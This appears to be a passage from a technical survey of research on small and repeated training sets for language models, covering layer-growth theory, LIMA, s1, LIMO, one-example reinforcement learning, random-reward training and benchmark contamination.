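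The most direct test used random labels. If the chance correlations in a small set matter only because they make the second layer grow, the labels shouldn't have to be correct. Liu and colleagues trained networks first on a small set with random labels and then on a large set with correct ones. These networks learned parity much faster than networks trained only on the large set. Their second layer also grew faster relative to the first, at a rate that depended on the size of the small set and not on whether its labels were correct. Results were similar for the single-index task, where the "random" labels came from the same function g but a different direction θ. A transformer also learned modular addition sooner after 50 passes over a small set with shuffled labels, even though those passes took up a fifth of its training.

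These networks can't have learned the correct answers from the small set, so at least part of the benefit must come from how training on it changes the weights. In the theory of reused examples, by contrast, the second use of an example helps by extracting more information from its correct label.

If the problem is an imbalance between layers, adjusting the layers directly should also help. Liu and colleagues tested this in networks without attention by varying the size of the starting weights, with about 42 million small training runs for each of two set sizes. At the default setting, training on the full population worked less well than training on a random subset. The two worked equally well when the first layer started with smaller weights and the other layers with larger ones. Using a higher learning rate for the first layer than for the second also greatly reduced the gap. The subset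 still had the practical advantage of working well over a much wider range of settings.

No standard method always gives the right balance. The maximal update parametrisation, a recipe for setting each layer's starting weights and learning rate, closed the gap on parity in networks at least 64 neurons wide, but not on the single-index task, even at a width of 1,024. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a tuned constant and multiplying the second layer's by the same constant closed the gap on both tasks, and the best constant didn't change with width.

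The evidence for transformers is less clear. AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, should make the balance between layers matter less. AdamW closed the gap in networks without attention, but the gap remained in the transformers, which were all trained with it. Liu and colleagues accept that a full explanation is more complicated than theirs and probably depends on the architecture.

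Enlarging the initial query and key matrices, which determine how attention is distributed, could still reduce the gap in transformers. On parity, training on fresh data worked best when these matrices started at eight times their usual size, which makes the initial attention scores 64 times larger. For 100 passes over a small set, the best factor was only two, and the six-phase schedule needed no change. Repetition and larger starting matrices seem to solve some of the same problem.

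Normalising the queries and keys, a common way to stabilise training, also nearly closed the gap on parity and the single-index task when batches were small. But it slowed learning on modular addition and on linear regression from examples in the input, and it increased overfitting on repeated data.

This behaviour partly resembles the toy model of attention. In both cases, two sets of weights multiply each other, so each learns slowly while the other is small or badly placed. Repetition can help one of them start growing. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained most of a transformer on a small set but updated selected matrices with fresh data. Among single matrices, using fresh data for the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, harmed training most. The value matrix is the closest counterpart to the toy model's matrix W, which also has to start learning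 before attention can. But nobody has shown that the two theories describe the same process, and the speed-up in the toy model comes from repeated content rather than chance correlations.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The gap was larger in deeper networks, as expected if an imbalance between layers compounds with depth. It was also larger for harder tasks. For the single-index model, it was wider with 80 inputs than with 40, and for parity with six relevant values, it was wider with 20 total values than with 10. Increasing the size of the repeated set in several phases widened the gap further.

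The theorem's bound for training directly on the population grows with √m, where m is the network's width, which suggests that wider networks should gain more from a small set. In the experiments, however, the small set's advantage was largest in networks of around 64 neurons and shrank as width increased. Liu and colleagues suggest that very wide networks with standard starting weights hardly change their first-layer features during training, so there is less feature learning to speed up. If they are right, the proof and the experiments describe somewhat different regimes.

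The repeated set can also be too small. On the single-index task, networks trained only on a small set improved quickly at first but ended with a higher loss, so the researchers switched them to a larger set partway through training. For parity, a single set of 16,384 examples was enough.

Liu and colleagues don't expect a smaller repeated set to be learned faster in ordinary linear regression. Several passes over the data can reduce the number of distinct examples needed, but they know of no result showing that repetition reduces the number of updates or the compute. A linear model also has no second layer of weights whose growth could help. They suspect that the speedup requires a task that is much harder to solve with limited compute than the number of examples alone would suggest, and they don't expect it in most ordinary text.

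### How far the proofs reach

The layer-growth theorem applies to a network that has a single type of neuron and learns the product of two inputs. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on more realistic networks and on other synthetic tasks, but not on greatest common divisors or eigenvalues.

Some of Charton and Kempe's results are also hard to derive from the theorem. It describes the first updates after a network starts from small random weights, but their GCD models had already learned many divisors before they stalled. The theorem also does not explain why two-set training failed when each batch came from only one set.

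The evidence that this explanation applies to pretrained language models is weaker still. Liu and colleagues cite the benefit of repeating worked solutions in fine-tuning as another case of a smaller repeated set being learned faster, but they did not train any pretrained models. Pretraining changes the size of the weights in every layer before fine-tuning begins, so there may be no slow layer left for a small sample to enlarge. A possible test is to fine-tune a model briefly on a small set with shuffled answers before giving it the correct ones. If the layer-growth explanation applies, the model should then learn from the correct answers faster, as the small networks did.

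## 2023–2025: fine-tuning on a thousand examples matches fine-tuning on many more

The theories of repetition mostly describe networks that start from random weights, whereas a pretrained model has already learned a great deal. In 2023, researchers began to report that pretrained models could adopt new behaviour from surprisingly few fine-tuning examples. The first results were for chat assistants, which people judge partly by style. In early 2025, two teams made the same claim for competition mathematics, where answers are right or wrong.

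### LIMA: a thousand examples of how to answer

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Other developers were using instruction datasets with up to millions of examples, and many then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Zhou and colleagues didn't use RLHF. They took 750 examples from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

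They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people. On this view, such fine-tuning almost entirely draws out what the model already learned, so a small set of examples should be enough.

To test LIMA, Zhou and colleagues gave it and other systems the same 300 prompts and asked crowd workers to compare the answers. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model that started from the same LLaMA weights but was trained on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

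The Alpaca comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because Alpaca's developers generated their examples automatically, while Zhou and colleagues carefully selected or wrote theirs. A separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, in which ChatGPT graded answers for helpfulness, gives better evidence. Training sets up to 16 times larger, all from the same filtered forum data, did not raise the grades. Leaving out the quality filter lowered the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Training only on how-to articles, whose prompts were less varied, also lowered it, but the articles differed from the forum answers in other ways too.

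Adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in live conversations from 45% to 76% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Without them, the model could already hold a conversation to some extent, which fits the idea that the examples drew out an existing ability.

Zhou and colleagues also found that validation perplexity was a poor guide to answer quality. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out forum answers rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers rose too. The same happened with smaller models and other mixtures of data. The researchers therefore chose the final version, from between the fifth and tenth of 15 training epochs, by reading answers to 50 held-out prompts.

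All these grades measure which answers people or other models prefer, and those answers may not be correct. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from GSM8k, a set of school math problems. The LIMA-tuned model got many of the test problems wrong, yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred its answers more often. LIMA's results therefore support the hypothesis for style and format, but they can't show that a thousand examples are enough for difficult reasoning.

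### s1: a thousand worked solutions out of 59,000

By January 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had shown that models could solve much harder problems by writing a long chain of thought first. Their developers had trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar results and settled on supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 worked solutions.

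They collected 59,029 questions, about half of them from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote a solution to each one. The researchers removed questions that shared long phrases with their test questions, then narrowed down the pool in three steps:

1. For quality, they dropped examples with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581.
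2. For difficulty, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496.
3. For diversity, they sorted the questions by subject, repeatedly picked a subject at random, and drew a question from it, favouring those with long solutions.

The final set, s1K, covers 50 subjects and includes 384 examples from sources the researchers trusted enough to exempt from the later filters.

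They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set for five epochs, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's developers had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Its score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions.

To test whether the selection mattered, the researchers trained the same model on other sets from the same pool. For this comparison, they made each model stop reasoning and answer after about 30,000 tokens, which changes some scores slightly.

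| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K (1,000 selected) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen for diversity only | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples with the longest solutions gave 90.4% on MATH-500 and 59.6% on GPQA, the highest GPQA score of any set tested. It did worse than s1K on AIME, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 36.7 points worse to no difference.

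The comparison between s1K and the full 59,000 examples is much better controlled than LIMA's comparison with Alpaca, because the pool, teacher and student stayed the same. On MATH-500 the two score about the same, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points worse to 2.2 points better for the full set. On AIME the full set solved one more problem out of 30, with an interval from 13.3 points worse to 20 points better. The AIME result is therefore compatible with both no benefit and a large benefit from the extra data.

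The teacher model may have limited how much the extra data could help. Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME, so a student that matched its score would have solved only two more problems than the model trained on all 59,000 examples, and three more than the one trained on s1K. A larger set of solutions from a stronger teacher might have helped more.

Training on the full set took 394 GPU-hours, about 56 times the 7 hours for s1K. The full set is larger by a similar factor, so both training runs probably made a similar number of passes over their data, with nearly 60 times as many updates in the larger run. The additional examples and updates together achieved little. Experiments in 2026 kept the number of updates equal.

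Some sets of 1,000 examples worked better than others. After fine-tuning on the set chosen for diversity alone, the model scored 26.7% on AIME, no higher than before. But on MATH-500, an easier test where chance affects scores less, the model scored at least 90% after training on any of the sets, up from 84%. Training on any thousand of these solutions produced most of that improvement, and careful selection added two or three points.

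The small set also saved less work than the training time suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues used the length of each solution to choose their examples, so they first had to generate solutions to all 59,029 questions.

### Separating the training data from extra reasoning time

s1's best-known score, 56.7% on AIME, comes from combining fine-tuning with a technique called budget forcing. The researchers shorten the model's reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, and the model then gives its best answer so far. They lengthen the reasoning by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often checks its work.

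Budget forcing accounts for a small part of the improvement. The model scored 50.0% on AIME without it and solved two more of the 30 problems with it. Budget forcing added 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 3 on GPQA. The choice of word used to extend the model's reasoning also made little measurable difference. After two extensions, "Wait" gave 53.3% on AIME and "Hmm" gave 50.0%, a difference of one problem.

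Muennighoff and colleagues found that the accuracy of their model, s1, rose with reasoning length, and they took this as a sign that it behaved like o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of this rise came from cutting the reasoning short. If a model has to answer after 500 tokens, it fails on problems that need more, and raising the limit restores its normal score. Wu found the same pattern in three other models, including the one from which s1 was trained, so fine-tuning on long solutions was not necessary to produce it.

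Extending the reasoning was less reliable. With more than four uses of "Wait", s1's accuracy went up and down because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. In three runs with the original Qwen model, two uses of "Wait" raised average accuracy from 13.3% to 15.6%, or two more correct answers out of 90. A model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions stayed at 77.8%.

Wu's criticism of the curve does not affect the gain from fine-tuning, which is visible without budget forcing. The size of that gain is uncertain because measurements of the same Qwen model before fine-tuning differ. On AIME 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% in a single run, Wu measured 13.3% over three runs, and LIMO reports 16.5% over 16 attempts per problem. Depending on the starting point, s1's 50.0% is an improvement of 23 to 37 points. These differences are in line with the variation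 that Hochlehnert and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed.

### LIMO: 817 solutions against 100,000

A few days after s1, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported an even higher score with 817 examples. It extended LIMA's hypothesis to reasoning, arguing that if pretraining has given a model the necessary knowledge, a few well-made demonstrations are enough to make it reason at length, however complex the task.

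The researchers started with tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that much stronger models, including R1, often failed to solve. The solutions came from official answers, human experts and several language models. The researchers read many of them together and looked for what the best had in common, such as clear structure, more detail at difficult steps and frequent checks of intermediate results. They used these features to select one set of solutions.

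They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model used in s1, for 15 epochs. They compared the result with two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on large public datasets.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% | 32.3% |
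| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% | 72.8% |

These comparisons do not isolate quantity, because the large sets contain different kinds of examples from the small ones. NuminaMath has conventional step-by-step solutions rather than the long, self-checking ones that reasoning models write. Training on NuminaMath made the model much worse, so the poor result has more to do with the kind of examples than their number.

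OpenThoughts is closer to LIMO because R1 wrote its solutions, but it also covers science, coding and puzzles, and its problems did not go through LIMO's difficulty filter. Its results look surprisingly weak. The model trained on it did worse than the original model on GPQA, and its score on a test of Chinese primary-school problems fell from 56.7% to 39.0%. By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues list Bespoke-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 17,000 solutions from R1, whose developers reported 93.0% on MATH-500 and 63.3% on AIME 2024. The OpenThoughts comparison may therefore understate what a large set of R1's solutions can do.

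LIMO led the OpenThoughts model by 7 points on AIME, which could be luck because the test has only 30 problems. Its 14-point lead on MATH-500 is about seven times the standard error, so that lead is real, whatever its cause. Ye and colleagues also mention that some of LIMO's long answers ended in repetition and that they then took the most likely final answer from the text, so an answer that never properly ended could still count as correct.

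The improvement over the original model does not seem to come from memorised test problems. GAIR-NLP's project page, *LIMO* (2025), reports that the fine-tuned model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, which took place in the month the team released the model. This is lower than its 57.1% on the 2024 exam, but still far above the original model's score on that earlier exam.

Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by fine-tuning an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored only 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH-500. According to the researchers, the two models have the same architecture, but Qwen2.5 was pretrained on better data, particularly for mathematics and code. This supports their claim that a small set works only if the model already has the relevant knowledge. It doesn't show whether Qwen2.5 could solve the problems before fine-tuning,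 which later work on reinforcement learning tested more directly.

LIMA, s1 and LIMO all trained on their examples at least five times, though their titles and abstracts don't emphasise this. Their results therefore combine small datasets with repetition.

### Which features of the examples matter

When a model is fine-tuned on a thousand examples, correct answers seem to matter less than one might expect. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K to be correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. They did not train a model on the correct solutions alone for comparison, so the errors may still have hurt performance.

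The difficulty of the problems appears to matter more. Ye and colleagues trained models on three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by R1. One set had easy problems from MATH, one had harder MATH problems, and one had past AIME problems. The model trained on the AIME set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the model trained on the easy set. Part of this gain could come from practice on the same competition, but that model also did best on MATH-500, with 91.2%.

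This experiment makes LIMO's elaborate selection look less important. Fine-tuning on 500 old exam problems chosen at random came within 6 points of fine-tuning on the 817 selected from tens of millions, a difference too small to measure reliably with one year's AIME. Even fine-tuning on the easy problems raised the score to about 35%, roughly twice the original model's.

Ye and colleagues also sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality and trained a model on each level. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH-500 than the one trained on the worst. But the best solutions explained more steps and checked them more often, and models trained on better solutions generally wrote longer answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good organisation from that of longer reasoning.

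In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems to two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used only solutions with correct final answers, so the problems and the correctness of the answers stayed constant. Then they trained four student models on each teacher's solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks.

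| Student | Average score, R1 solutions | Average score, gpt-oss solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Changing the teacher alone moved the average by 5 to 21 points. LIMO led the OpenThoughts model by 14.5 points on average, so a difference in the kind of solution could produce a gap that large even if the number of examples had no effect.

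All four students learned less from R1's solutions than from gpt-oss's, even though their training loss was lower on R1's, at 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6. As with LIMA, the loss was misleading, this time on the training data. Li and colleagues looked at the loss token by token and found that most tokens in both sets were easy to predict. The difficult ones were mainly words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Thus" or "Perhaps", and the two sets had similar losses on these. R1's solutions had a lower average loss because they contained more of the easy tokens.

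The researchers then used another language model to label each step of the reasoning. In R1's solutions, 33% of steps proposed a new approach and 62% continued an existing one. For gpt-oss, the shares were 23% and 75%. After proposing an approach, R1 immediately proposed another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The student models learned these patterns. Those trained on R1's solutions sometimes returned to ideas they had abandoned, and they still performed worse than those trained on gpt-oss's solutions, even with more training or triple the limit on answer length.

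Two experiments support this explanation. When Li and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the steps from every solution, models trained on gpt-oss's solutions generally lost more performance than those trained on R1's, some of which even improved. This suggests that more of R1's steps were dispensable. They also ranked R1's solutions by how many steps contained words such as "Alternatively". Training on the half with the fewest such steps raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%.

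When the researchers instead removed the longest fifth of R1's solutions, the average fell by 3 points for Qwen3-8B and 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, so length was not the problem. The longest solutions probably belong to the hardest problems, which would fit with Ye and colleagues' results on difficulty. However, Ye and colleagues regarded hesitant words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in their models' answers as signs of deeper thinking, while Li and colleagues counted "Perhaps" as a sign of unproductive branching. Both could be right if it helps to check a line of argument but not to keep starting new ones.

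### What larger sets still add

A thousand examples did not reach the limit of supervised fine-tuning for a model of this size. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples, without further reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues list its score on AIME 2024 as 72.6%, compared with 50.0% for s1 without budget forcing. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever achieve as much.

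The gap depends on the test. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's model scored 94.3%, only 1.7 points above s1 and slightly below LIMO's 94.8%. On AIME, it was 23 points ahead of s1 and 15 ahead of LIMO. A thousand examples seem to be enough to solve nearly all the problems on a test of mostly moderate difficulty, but not enough to match a much larger set on harder problems.

The source of the solutions, as well as their number, may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek used solutions from its own R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, while s1 was trained on solutions from Gemini, which scored 60.0%. Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 of R1's solutions, scored higher on AIME than the model trained on all 59,000 of Gemini's. But some of LIMO's solutions also came from R1, and LIMO still scored lower than DeepSeek's model.

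By 2026, supervised fine-tuning could bring a model of this size well above the scores of s1 and LIMO. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.5% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 500,000 solutions from R1, and 82.0% after fine-tuning on 500,000 from gpt-oss, averaged over 32 runs. The teachers were newer and the training much longer, so these results don't measure the effect of quantity either. But they show that researchers who want the highest scores from fine-tuning still use hundreds of thousands of examples.

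Li and colleagues' filtering experiment gives some indication of how much the last few hundred thousand solutions contribute. They split the solutions into two halves by the amount of branching and trained a model on each. The average of the two models' scores approximates the score from a typical half. For Qwen3-8B this average is 57.9%, compared with 57.4% for the full set. For Qwen2.5-7B both figures are 49.5%, although with a higher limit on answer length the halves averaged almost 2 points less than the full set. In a similar filtering experiment, the researchers kept the number of training steps the same when they removed data. If they did so here too, training made twice as many passes over each half, and the repeats helped about as much as the 250,000 solutions they replaced.

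## 2025: reinforcement learning on one problem, and rewards that carry no information

The superficial alignment hypothesis claims that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning may need fewer than a thousand examples. In 2025, two teams tried extreme cases of this idea using reinforcement learning. One trained models on a single mathematics problem, while the other used thousands of problems but assigned the rewards at random. Both reported large gains on standard tests.

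### One problem, two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. At each training step they gave the model 128 copies of the problem, and it wrote eight answers to each copy. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its final result was correct and 0 otherwise. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of eight, then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable.

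The best single problem was to find the equation of a circle through three points and the slope of a line cutting it. The model solved it in 22% of attempts before training. Over 2,000 training steps, the model wrote about two million answers to this problem, and its score on MATH-500 roughly doubled. The table compares this result with several others for the same model, including some that used a second problem about the force of wind on a sail.

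| Training | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| Circle problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Wind problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Wind problem, reward for format only | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Wind problem, no reward, 20 steps of encouraging varied output | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| No training, wind problem and a solution in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |

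The differences in scores between training on one problem and training on 1,209 are well within chance. For each trained model, Wang and colleagues reported the version with the best average on these same six tests, so all the trained scores are a little too high.

They found the two problems by training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. But the choice didn't matter much. Of the 14 problems they tried individually, 12 raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two gave training almost nothing to reinforce, because one was labeled with a wrong answer and the other was too hard.

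The official answer to the wind problem, 12.8, is slightly off. The wind speed is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%. Correcting the official answer made little difference to the results. The model evidently learned little mathematics from this problem, since it could already do nearly all of it.

### Improvement after the problem is solved

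The model solved its one training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. The average over the six tests rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem, and by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem. Late in training, the model's answers to the wind problem became a mix of the correct calculation and gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test questions remained readable and it still scored 74% on MATH-500.

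If all eight answers in a group are correct, none is better than average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. However, the training included an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output and so causes occasional mistakes. GRPO weights each answer by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. When one answer in eight is wrong, it is discouraged seven times as strongly as each correct answer is encouraged. Without the bonus, scores improved little after step 150. Wang and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the solved problem restrains exploration by penalising new habits that lead to wrong answers.

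They argue that this is not grokking, because adding weight decay had no noticeable effect. That argument is weak on its own, since networks can also grok without weight decay. The timing is better evidence. In grokking, test accuracy stays near chance long after the network has fitted its training data, but here about four fifths of the gain from training on the wind problem came in the first 100 steps.

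### How much of the gain is format

Wang and colleagues also rewarded the model for any answer with a final result in the required box, correct or not. With the wind problem, this produced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the average gain on the six tests. The results were about the same with all 1,209 problems, so most of the benefit of the larger set also came from format.

"Format" here includes finishing the answer as well as putting the result in a box. Before training, only 60% of the model's answers to MATH-500 contained a box, and about 40% ended in repetition. When a second language model judged whether each of these answers contained the correct result anywhere, the score was nearly the same as the automatic check's, so the automatic check had not been missing correct results outside the box. Many of the answers never reached a result, and training taught the model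 to finish them.

The other 7.4 points on MATH-500 came from rewarding correct answers. This gain depended on the problem, because training only on its last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, gave 65.4%, the same as the format reward. The full problem also requires setting up a formula, which may have reinforced more useful habits.

Some of this improvement needed no training. When the researchers put the wind problem and a solution the model had written into the prompt, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning on the same problem brought it to 79.2%.

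Some models gained less from training on one problem than from training on many. The average score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and to 49.1% with 1,209. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 43.6% on MATH-500 after training on one problem and 57.2% after training on the full set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only about two points on average from either. Training on one problem also didn't save compute, because the model generated at least as many answers as it did when training on the full set.

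In January 2026, *One Sample to Rule Them All* reported that training on a single mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one. These gains are hard to attribute to the content of the problem, and are easier to explain if the model learned to use its existing knowledge more consistently.

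### Random and wrong rewards

If training on one problem mostly changes habits, the rewards may not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of competition problems and varied only the rule for rewarding answers. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
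| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| The correct answer, training on a single problem | 26.0 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The wrong answers were the ones the model had given most often. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding them still helped because many were close to the correct answer, and because the model had to produce a readable result to earn the reward. Neither reason applies to rewards assigned at random.

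The gains depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse, though correct rewards still improved them somewhat. Shao and colleagues also repeated the one-problem training on ten models, and it worked well for the Qwen models but often failed for the others.

The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards for correct answers did clearly better than the others, which changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

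### How a random reward can strengthen a habit

Random rewards can have a systematic effect because of a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's reward relative to its group. GRPO maximises the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The limit prevents a single batch of answers from changing the model too much.

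With random rewards, A averages zero, so upward and downward pushes cancel as long as r stays within the limits. Once r exceeds 1 + ε, clipping removes upward pushes but keeps downward ones. Below 1 − ε, it removes downward pushes and keeps upward ones. If ε is 0.2, a token with an original probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, so clipping can push it in either direction. A token that started at 0.9 would reach the upper limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

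Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the clipping, either directly or by making only one update per batch of answers, which keeps r at 1 so that clipping never applies. Random rewards then gave no reliable improvement in 650 steps. Performance in individual runs without clipping sometimes rose or fell a lot by chance, so the comparison is noisy.

Strengthening a model's existing habits improves its scores only if those habits help it answer correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 96% of its answers. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code more often would have raised its score by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain.

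Prompting gave similar evidence. Making the model begin its answer by saying it would use Python raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama did not already use Python effectively.

The use of code can't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without code, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still improved MATH-500 scores as much as before. Less repetition may explain some of the remaining gains. With correct rewards, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, so accurate rewards seem to have had an effect that random ones did not.

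Researchers also disagree about the role of clipping. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites work arguing that the bias is too small to matter and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. The review considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an even stranger case, in which a version of OLMo-2 was trained on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by a string of random tokens instead of a problem. Rewards were assigned by coin toss. Accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different when the prompt contained only the random tokens. The paper reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Neither the random tokens nor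 the rewards had any mathematical content, so the instruction must have drawn out something already in the model. The instruction also specified how to lay out the final answer, so part of the gain may again come from formatting.

### Memorised test questions

A model may also do better because training makes it recall answers it saw in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each test question and counting how often a model reproduced the rest exactly.

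| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (another school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it scored 2%. This difference is strong evidence that its training data included many of the older questions.

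Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have seen the problems before. The model improved steadily on them when trained with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. When the researchers rewarded only wrong answers, accuracy fell quickly. They conclude that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 mainly by helping the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis.

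The evidence for contamination is stronger than the evidence that it caused the gains. Novelty is not the only difference between random arithmetic and competition mathematics, and habits such as finishing an answer or writing code may matter less in random arithmetic. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers alone. But when they retold the questions with a different story, it stopped using code. The model may have memorised types of question together with a method for each.

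*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the known contamination affects only test sets such as MATH-500, and that its own training problems do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't answer the main objection, which is about the test sets.

Low starting scores exaggerated some gains too. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, greatly lowered the base model's score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

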